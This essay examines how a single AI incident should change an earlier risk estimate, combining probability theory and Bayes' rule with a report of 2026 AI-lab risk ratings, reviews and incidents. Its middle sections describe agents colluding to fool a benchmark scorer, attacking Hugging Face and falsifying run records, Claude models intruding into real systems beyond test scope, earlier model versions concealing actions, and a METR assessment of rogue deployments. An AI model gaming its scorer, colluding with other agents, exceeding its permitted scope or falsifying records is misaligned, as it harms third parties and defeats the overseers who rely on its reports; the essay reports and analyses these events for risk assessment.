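# What an AI incident should teach us about the risk estimate made before it

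## What a risk estimate claims and how one event can bear on it

A risk estimate states, in numbers or words, how likely a specified harm is over a specified period and set of systems. Nuclear engineers were debating such estimates in the 1970s, and companies that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) now publish them for their own models. Most published AI estimates concern a catastrophe, meaning harm on a very large scale. The events so far have been smaller incidents, in which an AI system or its safeguards failed in a way that caused harm or could have.

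Suppose a developer estimates a 1 in 1,000 chance of some harm over the coming year, and then the harm occurs. The developer can fairly say that the event is compatible with the estimate, because about one in a thousand sound estimates of this size should end this way. But a developer with a hopeless estimate could make the same defense, and it would be strange if the event had no bearing on the estimate. How much bearing it has depends heavily on things other than the number, starting with exactly what the assessor claimed.

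An AI agent is a system that carries out a task over many steps on its own, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. A sandboxed test environment is a closed-off computer set-up meant to keep an agent's actions from affecting anything outside it. An AI system is misaligned when it pursues aims or uses methods that its developers did not intend.

### Rates, premises and capabilities

In February 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would, through its own actions, contribute to a later catastrophe. The company judged this risk "very low but not negligible". That is a rate claim, a claim about how probable a harm is. Its scope excludes threats in which people who intend harm play the central part, so the estimate does not cover a criminal's misuse of the model.

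No single event contradicts an estimated rate above zero. If the rate is given only in words, readers also can't tell how surprised to be by the event, since "very low" might mean one in a hundred or one in a million. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (Wilson, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes a partial remedy, which is to give a range and compare it with familiar chance events. An assessor who puts the chance of a harm between 25% and 50% believes it is at least as likely as getting two heads in two coin flips and at most as likely as getting heads in one flip. A chance of 1 in 1,000 is about the same as that of getting ten heads in a row.

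A rate rests on premises, which are factual assumptions such as that a monitor is running or that a filter covers all of a model's traffic. One observation can show whether a premise is true or false. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that in August 2026 the company disclosed an eleven-month gap in a safeguard. Anyone who had assumed that the filters covered those chats was wrong, whether or not any chat did harm. Conversely, a disaster may not disprove any premise. A single estimate can also have many premises. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, breaks Anthropic's later misalignment estimate into several claims, one of which rests on four sub-claims with further claims beneath them.

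A capability claim classifies a system by what it can do. For example, in a post that NDTV (2026) quoted, Anthropic wrote that it had expected its future models to come close to its safety policy's "AI Safety Level 4" threshold for autonomous AI research. One clear success refutes the claim that a system cannot do something, but a failure is much weaker evidence that it cannot, because the evaluators may have set the task badly or given up too early.

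In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) use a definition of risk from safety engineering, which combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity. They complain that most public attempts to estimate AI risk only measure what models can do, although capabilities are "sources of risks, not risks themselves". A risk estimate also depends on many other factors, such as who would attack whom and how. So an incident that reveals an unexpected capability shows that one input to the estimate was wrong, but someone still has to work out how much the estimate should change.

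### What a probability means for a single case

Rates are harder to interpret when the harm has never happened or could happen only once. "One half" has an obvious meaning for a long run of coin flips, but it is less clear what "1 in 1,000" means for one company's model in one year.

One tradition identifies probability with frequency. In its simplest version, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability*, the probability of an outcome is the share of actual cases, within some class, in which it occurred. This breaks down for a single trial. If someone tosses a coin only once, the definition makes its probability of heads either 1 or 0, even if the coin is fair. The mathematician Richard von Mises instead tied probability to endless hypothetical sequences of trials, and accepted that the phrase "probability of death" has "no meaning at all" when applied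 to one person.

For von Mises, a single case has no probability, so an incident cannot show that the probability for that case was wrong. The incident adds one to the count for a class of cases, and somebody has to choose the class. A man's chance of living to 80 depends on whether he is counted among males, non-smokers or philosophy professors. Similarly, an AI incident can be counted among all runs of that model, all sandbox tests of agents, or all of that developer's products, and the frequency of trouble will probably differ between these classes.

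The choice of class also fixes the exposure, which is the number of trials, flights, reactor-years or model runs over which the event could have occurred. Suppose each run has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a harm and the runs are independent. The chance of at least one harm in n runs is then 1 − 0.999ⁿ, or about 63% for a thousand runs, so a harm in those runs is roughly what we should expect. If the assessor meant 1 in 1,000 to cover all thousand runs together, the same harm is quite surprising. An estimate that doesn't state its exposure is therefore almost untestable.

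The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti (1989) took the opposite view in *Probabilism*, an essay that first appeared in 1931. He defined probability as a person's degree of doubt or conviction about an event whose outcome they do not know, so single cases pose no special problem. He later proposed measuring it by betting. Someone whose probability for a harm is 1 in 1,000 would buy or sell, for $1, a ticket that pays $1,000 if the harm occurs. But de Finetti concluded that whatever probability a person gives to a particular event, "no experience can prove him right, or wrong".

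The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that the orthodox version of this view permits states of opinion that people would normally call crazy. Berkovitz, in *On de Finetti's instrumentalist philosophy of probability*, thinks the objection misreads de Finetti, who wanted the judgment behind a probability to be rigorous and to use all the available information. If Berkovitz is right, an assessor can still be at fault for careless reasoning or for ignoring evidence. An incident may reveal such a fault, but the fact that the event happened is not itself a fault.

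Degrees of belief must also be consistent with one another. De Finetti's example is a numerologist who gives one lottery number a 9/10 chance of coming up and another 8/10, and who must therefore give at least a 7/10 chance to both coming up. The usual rule for learning extends this requirement over time. A person who becomes certain of some evidence should adopt the probabilities they previously held conditional on that evidence. So on the degree-of-belief reading, an incident changes the probabilities the assessor should give from then on, without refuting the earlier estimate.

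Calibration, the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies over many forecasts, connects the two readings. When a calibrated assessor gives many events a 10% chance, about a tenth of them occur. The philosopher Frank Ramsey, who also took probability to be a degree of belief, held that the best degree of belief that a yellow toadstool is unwholesome is in general the proportion of yellow toadstools that are. One event provides very little evidence about an assessor's calibration. For estimates near 1 in 1,000, even a few hundred forecasts don't provide much, because a calibrated assessor would most likely see none of the events happen.

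### Bayes' rule and one event

Bayes' rule gives the size of the change that an event should bring about, and its handiest form uses odds. The odds of a hypothesis are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, so a horse with odds of 7 to 5 on winning has a 7/12 chance. In the form that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) calls the odds ratio rule:

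posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior is the probability (here, the odds) someone gives a hypothesis before considering the new evidence, and the posterior is what they give it afterwards. The likelihood ratio, or Bayes factor, is how many times more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under another.

One hypothesis is that the developer who said 1 in 1,000 for the year was right. The other is that the developer overlooked something and the true chance is 1 in 50. Before the year begins, a well-informed outsider thinks an oversight is 5% likely, which is odds of 1 to 19. Then the harm occurs. The harm was 20 times as likely if there was an oversight (1 in 50) as if there was none (1 in 1,000), so the likelihood ratio is 20. The posterior odds are 1/19 × 20, or 20 to 19, and the outsider should now think an oversight about 51% likely.

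The outsider was fairly confident in the estimate and now gives it roughly even odds of being right. Averaged over both hypotheses, the chance of the same harm in the following year rises from about 1 in 510 to about 1 in 93, assuming nobody fixes anything in between.

This result depends on two numbers that did not come from the event. If the outsider had trusted the developer more and put the chance of an oversight at 1 in 1,000, the posterior would be only about 2%. If the rival hypothesis had been milder, with a true chance of 1 in 500, the likelihood ratio would be 2, and the original 5% would become about 10%. Two people can therefore agree on every fact of an incident, apply the same rule correctly, and still reach very different opinions of the estimate.

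A year without harm is also evidence, but much weaker. Its likelihood ratio in the original example is 0.98/0.999, or about 0.98, which moves the outsider from 5% to 4.9%. Halving the odds of an oversight would take about 36 such years. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, used this kind of evidence in its review of Anthropic's February report. It agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but added that it would have been less confident if Claude Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without major incidents. A few weeks without incident are weak evidence about a catastrophe that was improbable on any hypothesis. They are stronger evidence if a dangerous model would probably have caused lesser trouble by then, and a model in wide public use accumulates exposure quickly.

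### Chance inside a model and doubt about the model

In the worked example, 1 in 1,000 is a probability calculated within the developer's model of the world, while 5% expresses doubt about whether that model is right. Wilson and colleagues similarly distinguish random variation, which study cannot fully remove, from lack of knowledge, which study can reduce. Touzet and colleagues attribute much of the uncertainty about advanced AI to lack of knowledge. Historical data are scarce, and developers train these systems by optimising billions of free variables instead of designing them part by part, so they have no blueprint from which to predict behaviour.

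Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked out what this kind of doubt does to very small probabilities. A report that puts a catastrophe at one in a billion really gives the chance of catastrophe on the condition that the report's own argument is sound. Write X for the catastrophe and A for the soundness of the argument. The probability that people actually want is

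P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

where the upright bar means "given". Suppose the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe has a 1 in 1,000 chance if it is. The total is then just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. If the catastrophe did occur, Ord and colleagues point out, a flaw would be a much likelier explanation than a one-in-a-billion accident. The odds form gives the margin. Prior odds of 1 to 999 in favour of a flaw, times a likelihood ratio of one million, come to about 1,000 to 1.

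If the estimate were 1 in 1,000 instead of one in a billion and everything else stayed the same, the harm would be as probable with a sound argument as with a flawed one. The likelihood ratio would be 1, so the harm's occurrence would be no evidence of a flaw. For a given amount of doubt about the argument, then, a single event is stronger evidence of a flaw when the stated estimate is smaller.

Ord and colleagues consider 1 in 1,000 a rather optimistic estimate of the chance that an argument is flawed. They cite a statistical estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them scrutinised papers as closely as top-tier journals do, and retraction catches only serious, visible errors. An argument can fail in its background theory, in the model that applies the theory to the case, or in its calculations. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one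 piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric ones. A second argument, independent of the first, can reduce the doubt but not eliminate it.

A flawed argument can overstate a danger as well as understate it, and Ord and colleagues concede this for estimates in general. They argue that extremely low estimates are different because practically any other value would be higher. For example, the true risk could be several percentage points below an estimate of 10%, but only a tiny amount below an estimate of one in a billion.

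Reviewers can find reasons to doubt a risk argument before any incident occurs. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR read Anthropic's argument that the catastrophic risk from AI-automated research was very low and found that Anthropic had not adequately supported that conclusion. If an incident does occur, any flaw in the argument existed before it, so someone who then asks whether the argument was flawed is asking about the past. De Finetti wrote in a 1974 preface, quoted in Bayesian Spectacles' *PROBABILITY DOES NOT EXIST (Part III)*, that it makes no difference whether one is uncertain about an unforeseeable future or an unnoticed past. A strict follower of von Mises would have to treat the argument as one member of a large class of arguments and ask how often those fail, which is roughly what Ord and his colleagues do with retraction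 rates.

People who agree on all of this arithmetic can still disagree about what an incident should teach. Some hold that a sound estimate already allowed for the incident and should hardly change when it happens. Others apply Cournot's principle, under which a probability claim is discredited if someone specifies an event in advance, calls it extremely unlikely, and it then happens. Others, as in accident investigation, study the event's causes and judge the estimate by whether investigators find that its premises held. Still others think an estimator can be judged only on a long record of forecasts, checked for calibration or graded with scoring rules.

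## What AI developers and evaluators estimated in 2026, and what then happened

Anthropic and METR expressed their main risk estimates from the first half of 2026 in words, not numbers. Each estimate describes how dangerous the models were at a particular time, given the safeguards around them. From July onwards, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed a series of incidents. Some had happened before Anthropic issued its ratings, but the company had not yet noticed them.

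### Anthropic's ratings in February

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) covers all of the company's models, including any used only internally, and is broader than the same month's report on Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic used "catastrophic" to mean the most severe harms that advanced AI might cause, such as existential threats or "fundamental destabilization of global systems". The company rated four threats.

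| Threat | What Anthropic meant by it | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage | A model uses its access inside an organisation to tamper with systems or decisions, which raises the risk of a later catastrophe | "Very low but not negligible" |
| Automated research | AI speeds up research so much that it upsets the balance of power or, if AI systems also have dangerous goals, leads to catastrophe | "Very low" |
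| Existing kinds of chemical and biological weapons | Individuals or small groups with limited resources use AI to gain access to such weapons | "Very low but not negligible" |
| New kinds of chemical and biological weapons | Better-resourced groups, such as teams with expert backing, create and use weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19 | "Low risk, but with substantial uncertainty" |

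The sabotage in the first row can include acts that only make a later catastrophe more likely, such as a model distorting the results of safety research. Anthropic gave priority to sabotage that could raise the probability of a global catastrophe by at least half. If that probability were 2%, such sabotage would raise it to 3% or more. Most break-ins to computer systems could have only a much smaller effect.

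Anthropic also described two situations to show how it judged the likelihood of serious sabotage. It would consider sabotage "very unlikely" if models could not reliably carry out complex technical work and people closely reviewed whatever they did, and "highly plausible" if models routinely did the work of senior technical staff with very little oversight. Claude Opus 4.6 was between the two. It could do many tasks that would take a specialist hours, though not with full reliability, and Anthropic used it both with and without a human operator.

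The company rated the risk near the bottom of this range mainly because it did not believe the model consistently pursued dangerous goals. It also judged that the model was not good enough at deception to invalidate the tests. Monitoring and security controls added protection.

METR accepted the sabotage rating in its March review and faulted the support for the automated-research rating in its May review.

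### The April update

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) followed on April 7. It covered Claude Mythos Preview, a much more capable model that Anthropic offered only to selected customers. The company considered this its best-aligned model so far, yet rated the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models".

Anthropic reached this rating by separately assessing how likely the model was to attempt something harmful and how likely an attempt was to succeed despite monitoring and security. Under this approach, a better-aligned model can be more dangerous. Anthropic gave no numbers, but if a new model were half as likely as the old one to attempt sabotage and three times as likely to succeed when it tried, the risk would rise by half. Claude Mythos Preview was better at getting around restrictions than earlier models, and people used it with less supervision. Anthropic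 had seen it take misaligned actions to complete difficult tasks, and in rare cases earlier versions had concealed what they were doing.

The company also argued that if any of its older models had been pursuing dangerous goals, their heavy use should have produced warning signs by then, and it had seen none. But it gave this argument less weight than before, because the increase in capability from Claude Opus 4.6 was larger than those between previous releases.

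Anthropic also admitted finding errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. It did not think these errors posed significant risks with a model at this level, but thought they reflected "a standard of rigor that would be insufficient for more capable future models".

The February and April ratings are hard to compare because the company changed what it was rating. In February, sabotage could include innocent mistakes a model made when the stakes were high. The April estimate excluded "honest mistakes". It also excluded dangers from use outside the company, because so few customers had access. A narrower scope should lower an estimate if nothing else changes, so risk may have increased more between the two models than the wording of the ratings suggests.

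### METR on rogue deployments

In May METR published its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally between February 16 and March 16. METR asked whether these agents could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents that run autonomously without human knowledge or permission.

METR organised the evidence under means (the harmful actions the agents could take), motive (whether they might attempt them) and opportunity (whether an attempt could succeed given the safeguards). It concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for starting small rogue deployments, but lacked the means to make such deployments "highly robust" against a company's efforts to find them and shut them down. METR expected the plausible robustness of these deployments to "increase substantially in the coming months".

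A small rogue deployment in the spring of 2026 would have been consistent with this estimate, while a highly robust one would have contradicted it. METR's forecast that robustness would increase is harder to check because it includes no number, so people could reasonably disagree about whether a particular event in July or August showed as large an increase as METR expected.

The four companies gave METR unusually good access. It could test their most capable internal models, read the models' unedited reasoning and see non-public information about how the companies monitored their agents. But any company could have withdrawn silently, and each could redact or anonymise information about itself. METR also acknowledged that its need for good relations with the companies had affected some of its decisions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that mattered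 little to its main conclusions.

In June Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 with a system card, the document a developer publishes about a new model's abilities and safety. The card's summary described the alignment risk as "low". On June 25 Anthropic corrected this to "very low" to match the main text. Seven weeks later it raised its misalignment rating from "very low" to "low", a change the same size as the error in the summary.

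### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was one of the companies in METR's assessment. In July, about four months after the period METR studied, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published on August 26, gives an outside account of what the agents did.

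On July 7 and 8 OpenAI began running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether an AI system can exploit specified flaws in software. The agents used several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal model that OpenAI called highly persistent. Some of the tasks were impossible because the benchmark's developers had unintentionally included flaws that cannot be exploited. Many of the agents with impossible tasks started looking for ways to cheat. While doing so, they found a way to exchange messages, although OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another.

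The first message on the main message board was posted on the evening of July 8. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had joined and sent over a thousand messages. By the end of July 13, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

Most of this activity went into finding a general way to fool the program that scored the agents' work. The agents divided the labour. One agent sent hundreds of assignments to others, about a tenth of all the assignments on the board during the periods when it was active. Some agents joined experiments that could have made them fail their own task but would produce information for the rest. METR found that together the agents reached milestones they could not have reached separately.

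The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this project and began on July 11. By that afternoon, about 700 agents were taking part, and roughly 60% of the messages and files on the board related to the attack. METR concluded that the attack's main purpose was to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal the answers. The agents' written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as outside the scope of their tasks and joined it anyway.

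Many of the agents' runs ended early on July 12, and the activity wound down. The investigators do not know why so many stopped then, so their account is not evidence that OpenAI noticed the attack and intervened.

Much of the effort was also unnecessary. In their plans, the agents assumed that the scorer would read the record of each run and disqualify any agent that had obtained its answer in the wrong way. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never set up such a check. The same assumption led agents to research ways of tampering with the records of their own runs. In about 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated, agents falsified some part of the record, always on a small scale. This rate is low, but developers depend on such records for monitoring and later investigation.

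### How much the investigators could see

Two METR staff members, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, worked on the investigation with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between July 29 and August 16. OpenAI had planned only the first visit, but invited them back to answer questions about the data and then to provide a more complete set of transcripts.

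The investigators had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts. They could not read all of this text themselves and relied heavily on AI agents that they described as "often-unreliable". A small fraction of the relevant activity was missing from the data. OpenAI could redact any non-public information, but METR reported that the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where it noted otherwise. METR took no payment, but it used OpenAI's models for free and estimated that this use was worth about $400,000.

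METR said it wanted AI companies to keep inviting outside investigators after serious incidents, and it knew that a damaging report might discourage them. It acknowledged that this affected some judgment calls during drafting and editing, but it stood by its substantive claims.

OpenAI also limited the investigation to June 26 through July 13, and almost all of the transcripts came from July 7 or later. The scope excluded earlier incidents during training, a compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, and the company's plans for fixing the problems. METR's account is therefore good evidence about what the agents did in one week of July, but much weaker evidence about which warnings OpenAI had before then.

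### Intrusions by Claude models

The blogger thezvi (2026) writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the events at OpenAI prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 old test runs. On July 30, Anthropic reported that the review had found three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems.

The review was incomplete because the AI agent Anthropic used to search for the relevant transcripts missed some of them, according to the company's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on September 9. Anthropic found the missing transcripts in August, while it was gathering material for METR, and discovered a fourth intrusion. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The wider search found the same four incidents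 and no others of similar or greater severity.

All four took place in cybersecurity tests that the same outside partner had built. The testers told Claude that it was working in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet. The models were running without their usual cybersecurity safeguards, as is standard in such tests.

The fourth intrusion happened in January 2026 and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Nobody at Anthropic knew about it until August, so the company rated the model's sabotage risk in February without knowing that a version of it had already broken into a real system. In April, Anthropic argued that earlier models would have given warning signs if they had been pursuing dangerous goals. The intrusion shows that a serious event could go unnoticed for about seven months, though an intrusion in a test does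 not prove that a model has such a goal.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported a separate incident on August 4. AISI had asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. This time the model had been given internet access deliberately, which was routine in AISI's cybersecurity tests but has since been stopped. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the intended scope of the test in nine of 43 runs, and that its actions affected real people and organisations. Anthropic published this assessment on October 23, more than two months after revising its risk rating.

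The two cases give very different frequencies. Three incidents in 141,006 runs is about one in 47,000, while nine runs in 43 is about one in five. The first figure comes from a broad collection of security tests in which Anthropic thought Claude could have reached the internet, and the second from a single challenge in which AISI had supplied the connection. Neither is an estimate of how often Claude misbehaves in ordinary use, where it has its safeguards and people mostly ask it for other things.

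Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 31, 2026) attributes the incidents to a failure of operational security and to two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic had described both faults in earlier system cards. The new information was that they had led to intrusions into real systems.

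### The missing biological filters

Anthropic's other major disclosure was about missing safeguards rather than a model's aims. In May 2025 the company began deploying models with filters that block help with biological weapons. Until April 2026 these filters did not run on any traffic from its human feedback platforms, where contractors hold conversations with models and rate the answers. The Next Web reported that about 50,000 people had access through these platforms and produced around 133 million exchanges. A setting that Anthropic intended only for internal use had switched off both the filters and the logging, so there was no record of suspicious conversations to review.

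After discovering the gap, Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 5 to check everything that people had typed during the affected period. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of these, and another 378 came from exercises in which people deliberately tried to make the models misbehave. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 randomly chosen transcripts from the exercises, and found no clearly concerning misuse. A few conversations could have been put to both harmless and harmful use.

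Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. This is reassuring about the 133 million exchanges if the model doing the checking was good at recognising dangerous material. But the gap had lasted eleven months, which leaves more doubt about Anthropic's other safeguards. The company inferred an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us".

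In a smaller failure on the same platforms, a few contractors obtained access to models outside their assigned work. Anthropic confirmed this after an outside tip in April 2026. For about two weeks, their access included Claude Mythos Preview without its blocking biological filters. The company contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it. The contractors did not obtain customer data or the model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy.

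### How Anthropic changed its ratings

Anthropic published its next risk report on August 14, describing the situation up to July 15. It renamed the first threat, which it had called "sabotage" in February, to "misalignment in high-stakes settings" and raised its rating for this threat from "very low" to "low". The estimate focused on Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model called Model 2, which Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) described as apparently more powerful than Mythos.

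Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August sets out the argument more formally than its predecessors, as a series of numbered claims. It divides the main part of the risk into three kinds of misalignment: kinds that Anthropic already knows about, unknown kinds that would appear across a wide range of situations, and unknown kinds that would appear only in particular ones. As thezvi summarises the method, Anthropic breaks down the risk from each kind in the same way:

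risk = probability that it occurs × expected harm if it occurs × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent

The total is the sum over the three kinds. Anthropic did not put numbers into this formula, but argued that at least one factor was small for each kind. For example, it thought it "very unlikely" that its models had an unknown and severe form of misalignment that appeared across many situations. Known misalignment was certainly present, but Anthropic expected little catastrophic harm from it. Many of the steps rely on the first claim, that the models are unlikely to have "strong covert capabilities". If a model were good at hiding what it was doing, a lack of bad signs would be much weaker evidence that it was safe.

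According to the passages The Next Web quotes, Anthropic thought its arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'" but chose "low" because of "recent incident disclosures related to model behavior in cybersecurity evaluations". The Next Web interprets this as a response to uncertainty and not to new evidence, but the two are hard to separate, because an incident that gives a company good reason to be less sure of its argument is evidence about that argument. Anthropic seems to have kept its calculation roughly as it was and allowed more for the possibility of a mistake in it.

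Anthropic treats misalignment that somebody deliberately builds into a model as a separate risk, and rates that risk "low". thezvi points out that this alone would keep the overall rating from going below "low", because a total cannot be smaller than one of its parts. On that reading, Anthropic could not have kept its earlier rating of "very low" even without the incidents. But Anthropic may have been using "low" loosely, as it did in February, when it summed up all four of its ratings with that word.

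Staff at Anthropic disagreed about raising the rating. The company gave Claude Mythos 5 access to internal documents and messages and asked it to review a draft of the misalignment section. The model's review, which Anthropic published, describes the decision as "genuinely contested inside the company", with senior people on both sides. It also criticises one section as "more reassuring than the full record supports", and objects that Anthropic had completely redacted one of the most informative incidents about its models' alignment. Anthropic called the criticisms fair. The review's praise is weak evidence because a Claude model was assessing a report on Claude models, but Anthropic had little reason to publish unfounded criticisms of itself.

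Anthropic later judged that the biological weapons risk in February had been "low", rather than the "very low" it had published. It wrote that the February report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". Unlike the misalignment revision, this one has a simple explanation: Anthropic had left a large group of users out of the estimate, and the filters had not been protecting against them.

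The other ratings are harder to compare between February and August because Anthropic had also rewritten two of the thresholds in its safety policy. The threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons used to apply to AI that could "significantly help" people trying to make them. It now applies to AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise, which is a higher threshold. Anthropic reported that its models might provide significant help but did not meet the new threshold.

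### METR's reviews in the autumn

On October 20, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's assessment of the new misalignment rating in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low as of July, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and less to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

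Anthropic's first claim is also about the limits of what its models can do, so the two sides partly overlap. But most of its other claims are about how well the models behave and how well the safeguards work. The rating may last longer if the risk was low for those reasons, because well-aligned and closely monitored models could stay low-risk as they improve. If the risk was low mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, a much more capable model could make the rating obsolete, even with the same training methods and monitoring.

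The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and had no wider access to the company's data. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions in response to its comments.

METR had much better access for its assessment of automated research. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, drew on a private version of the August report and on extensive non-public data. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low. Anthropic had reported that AI was significantly speeding up the company's own research, though not yet doubling its pace, and that its clearest tests no longer registered improvements in its models. METR thought it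 plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research by then, and doubted whether Anthropic had correctly judged what they could do.

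## The view that one incident should change a sound estimate very little

An assessor whose estimate already allows for an occasional incident has little to learn when one happens. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, argued for this view in his 2024 essay "Against Learning From Dramatic Events". The essay is mostly about pandemics, terrorism and scandals, and it opens with the dispute over whether COVID-19 escaped from a laboratory. Alexander thinks the answer should hardly change anyone's opinion of how dangerous virus research is.

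### Two theories about laboratory leaks

Suppose that before COVID-19 someone found two theories equally plausible. The chance that a laboratory leak causes a pandemic is 33% per decade under one theory and 10% under the other. The person's forecast for a decade is then the average, about 21%.

If a leak then causes a pandemic, which is 3.3 times as likely under the 33% theory as under the 10% theory, the probability of the 33% theory rises from 50% to about 77%. The forecast for the next decade becomes 0.77 × 33% + 0.23 × 10%, or a little under 28% (Alexander gets 27.5% because he rounds earlier). If the decade instead passes without a leak, the probability of the 33% theory falls from 50% to about 43%, and the forecast falls to about 20%.

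Alexander doubts that the 7.5-point difference between the two forecasts should decide whether to ban dangerous virus research. Anyone who would ban it at a risk of 27.5% per decade should probably ban it at 20% too.

The person's opinion of the theories changed much more than the forecast, which moved little because the theories differed only by a factor of about three and neither made a leak very surprising. In the earlier example of a developer who said 1 in 1,000, the rival hypothesis put the chance 20 times higher, and the same rule raised the outsider's forecast more than fivefold. Alexander's result therefore applies only to people who had already given substantial weight to a fairly high rate.

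Alexander advises estimating how often disasters will happen before one occurs. Before the attacks of September 11, 2001, analysts could have counted past terrorist attacks, small and large, and estimated how often to expect an enormous one. Alexander supposes the answer was once in 50 years. The government could then have asked whether it would regret its level of spending when that attack came, and set the level accordingly. After the attack, it would have checked its estimate and carried on. In Alexander's view, the United States was instead so surprised that it overreacted, eventually invading Iraq.

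Overreaction can also make people alternate between opposite mistakes. Alexander belongs to the effective altruism movement, which tries to do good as efficiently as possible. After the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency company whose founder was a major supporter, critics told the movement to denounce deceptive chief executives early and to insist on strong boards. After OpenAI's board tried and failed to remove its chief executive, the critics said to accuse nobody without decisive proof and to be wary of strong boards. Alexander thinks the right policy is somewhere in between and that people can find it only by looking at many cases.

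The number of incidents to expect also depends on exposure. If 10% of people have sexually harassed someone, a community of 10,000 contains about 1,000 harassers, and a news story about one of them shouldn't change anyone's opinion of the community. Similarly, a company that runs hundreds of millions of AI tests should expect some of them to go badly. Which incidents people hear about depends on who looks for them and who reports them. Anthropic found its four intrusions by searching its old records, and a company that never searched would have had none to report.

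But the harassment example works because somebody has estimated the rate. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had published how many intrusions it expected, so nobody can check whether the incidents of 2026 were consistent with their forecasts. Someone who says "We always knew this could happen" could have expected one such event a year or one a century.

### When Alexander would make a large change

Alexander grants several exceptions. A city hit by a hurricane needs help even if nobody's forecast of hurricanes changes. A dramatic event can remind people to add years of neglected data to an old model, or it can expose a flaw in the model, for example if investigators find that an organisation has only just taken up terrorism. Some events are so improbable that a single one should change people's estimates a lot. Alexander writes that anyone who learns that King Charles is secretly a lizard alien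 should become much more suspicious of Joe Biden. Some events also show how a particular person behaves. Someone whose spouse cheats at the first opportunity should expect it to happen again.

These exceptions cover much of what people want to know after an AI incident. OpenAI's agents found a way to exchange messages although the company had meant to isolate them, so any estimate that assumed isolation was flawed. The unfaithful spouse may be an even closer comparison, because a developer runs many copies of one model, and what one copy does is evidence about what the others would do in the same situation. Alexander's rule fits best when the question is how often a familiar kind of event occurs and its causes haven't changed.

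Alexander also claims that dramatic events matter a great deal for coordination. Hollywood insiders already knew that abuse was common when newspapers reported that the film producer Harvey Weinstein had abused women. After the reports, people who wanted to act expected others to support them. An event can therefore justify a campaign or a new law at that moment without justifying a new estimate, so a burst of political activity after an AI incident is poor evidence that earlier risk estimates were wrong.

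### The Hugging Face attack as "priced in"

Alexander took much the same view of the attack on Hugging Face. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* calls it "a natural outgrowth of those two priced-in facts": AI systems had been finding strange ways to cheat on tests for years, and they had recently become about as good at hacking as the best humans, or better. Investors say that news is priced in when a share price already reflects it.

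Alexander still treated the attack as important. In the same post, Alexander called it a textbook example of an AI system pursuing success at its task in ways its developers did not intend, noted that *AI 2027*, a forecast scenario, had predicted goals of this kind, and asked how many similar events had gone unreported. Even someone who expected the attack could learn from how it came to light.

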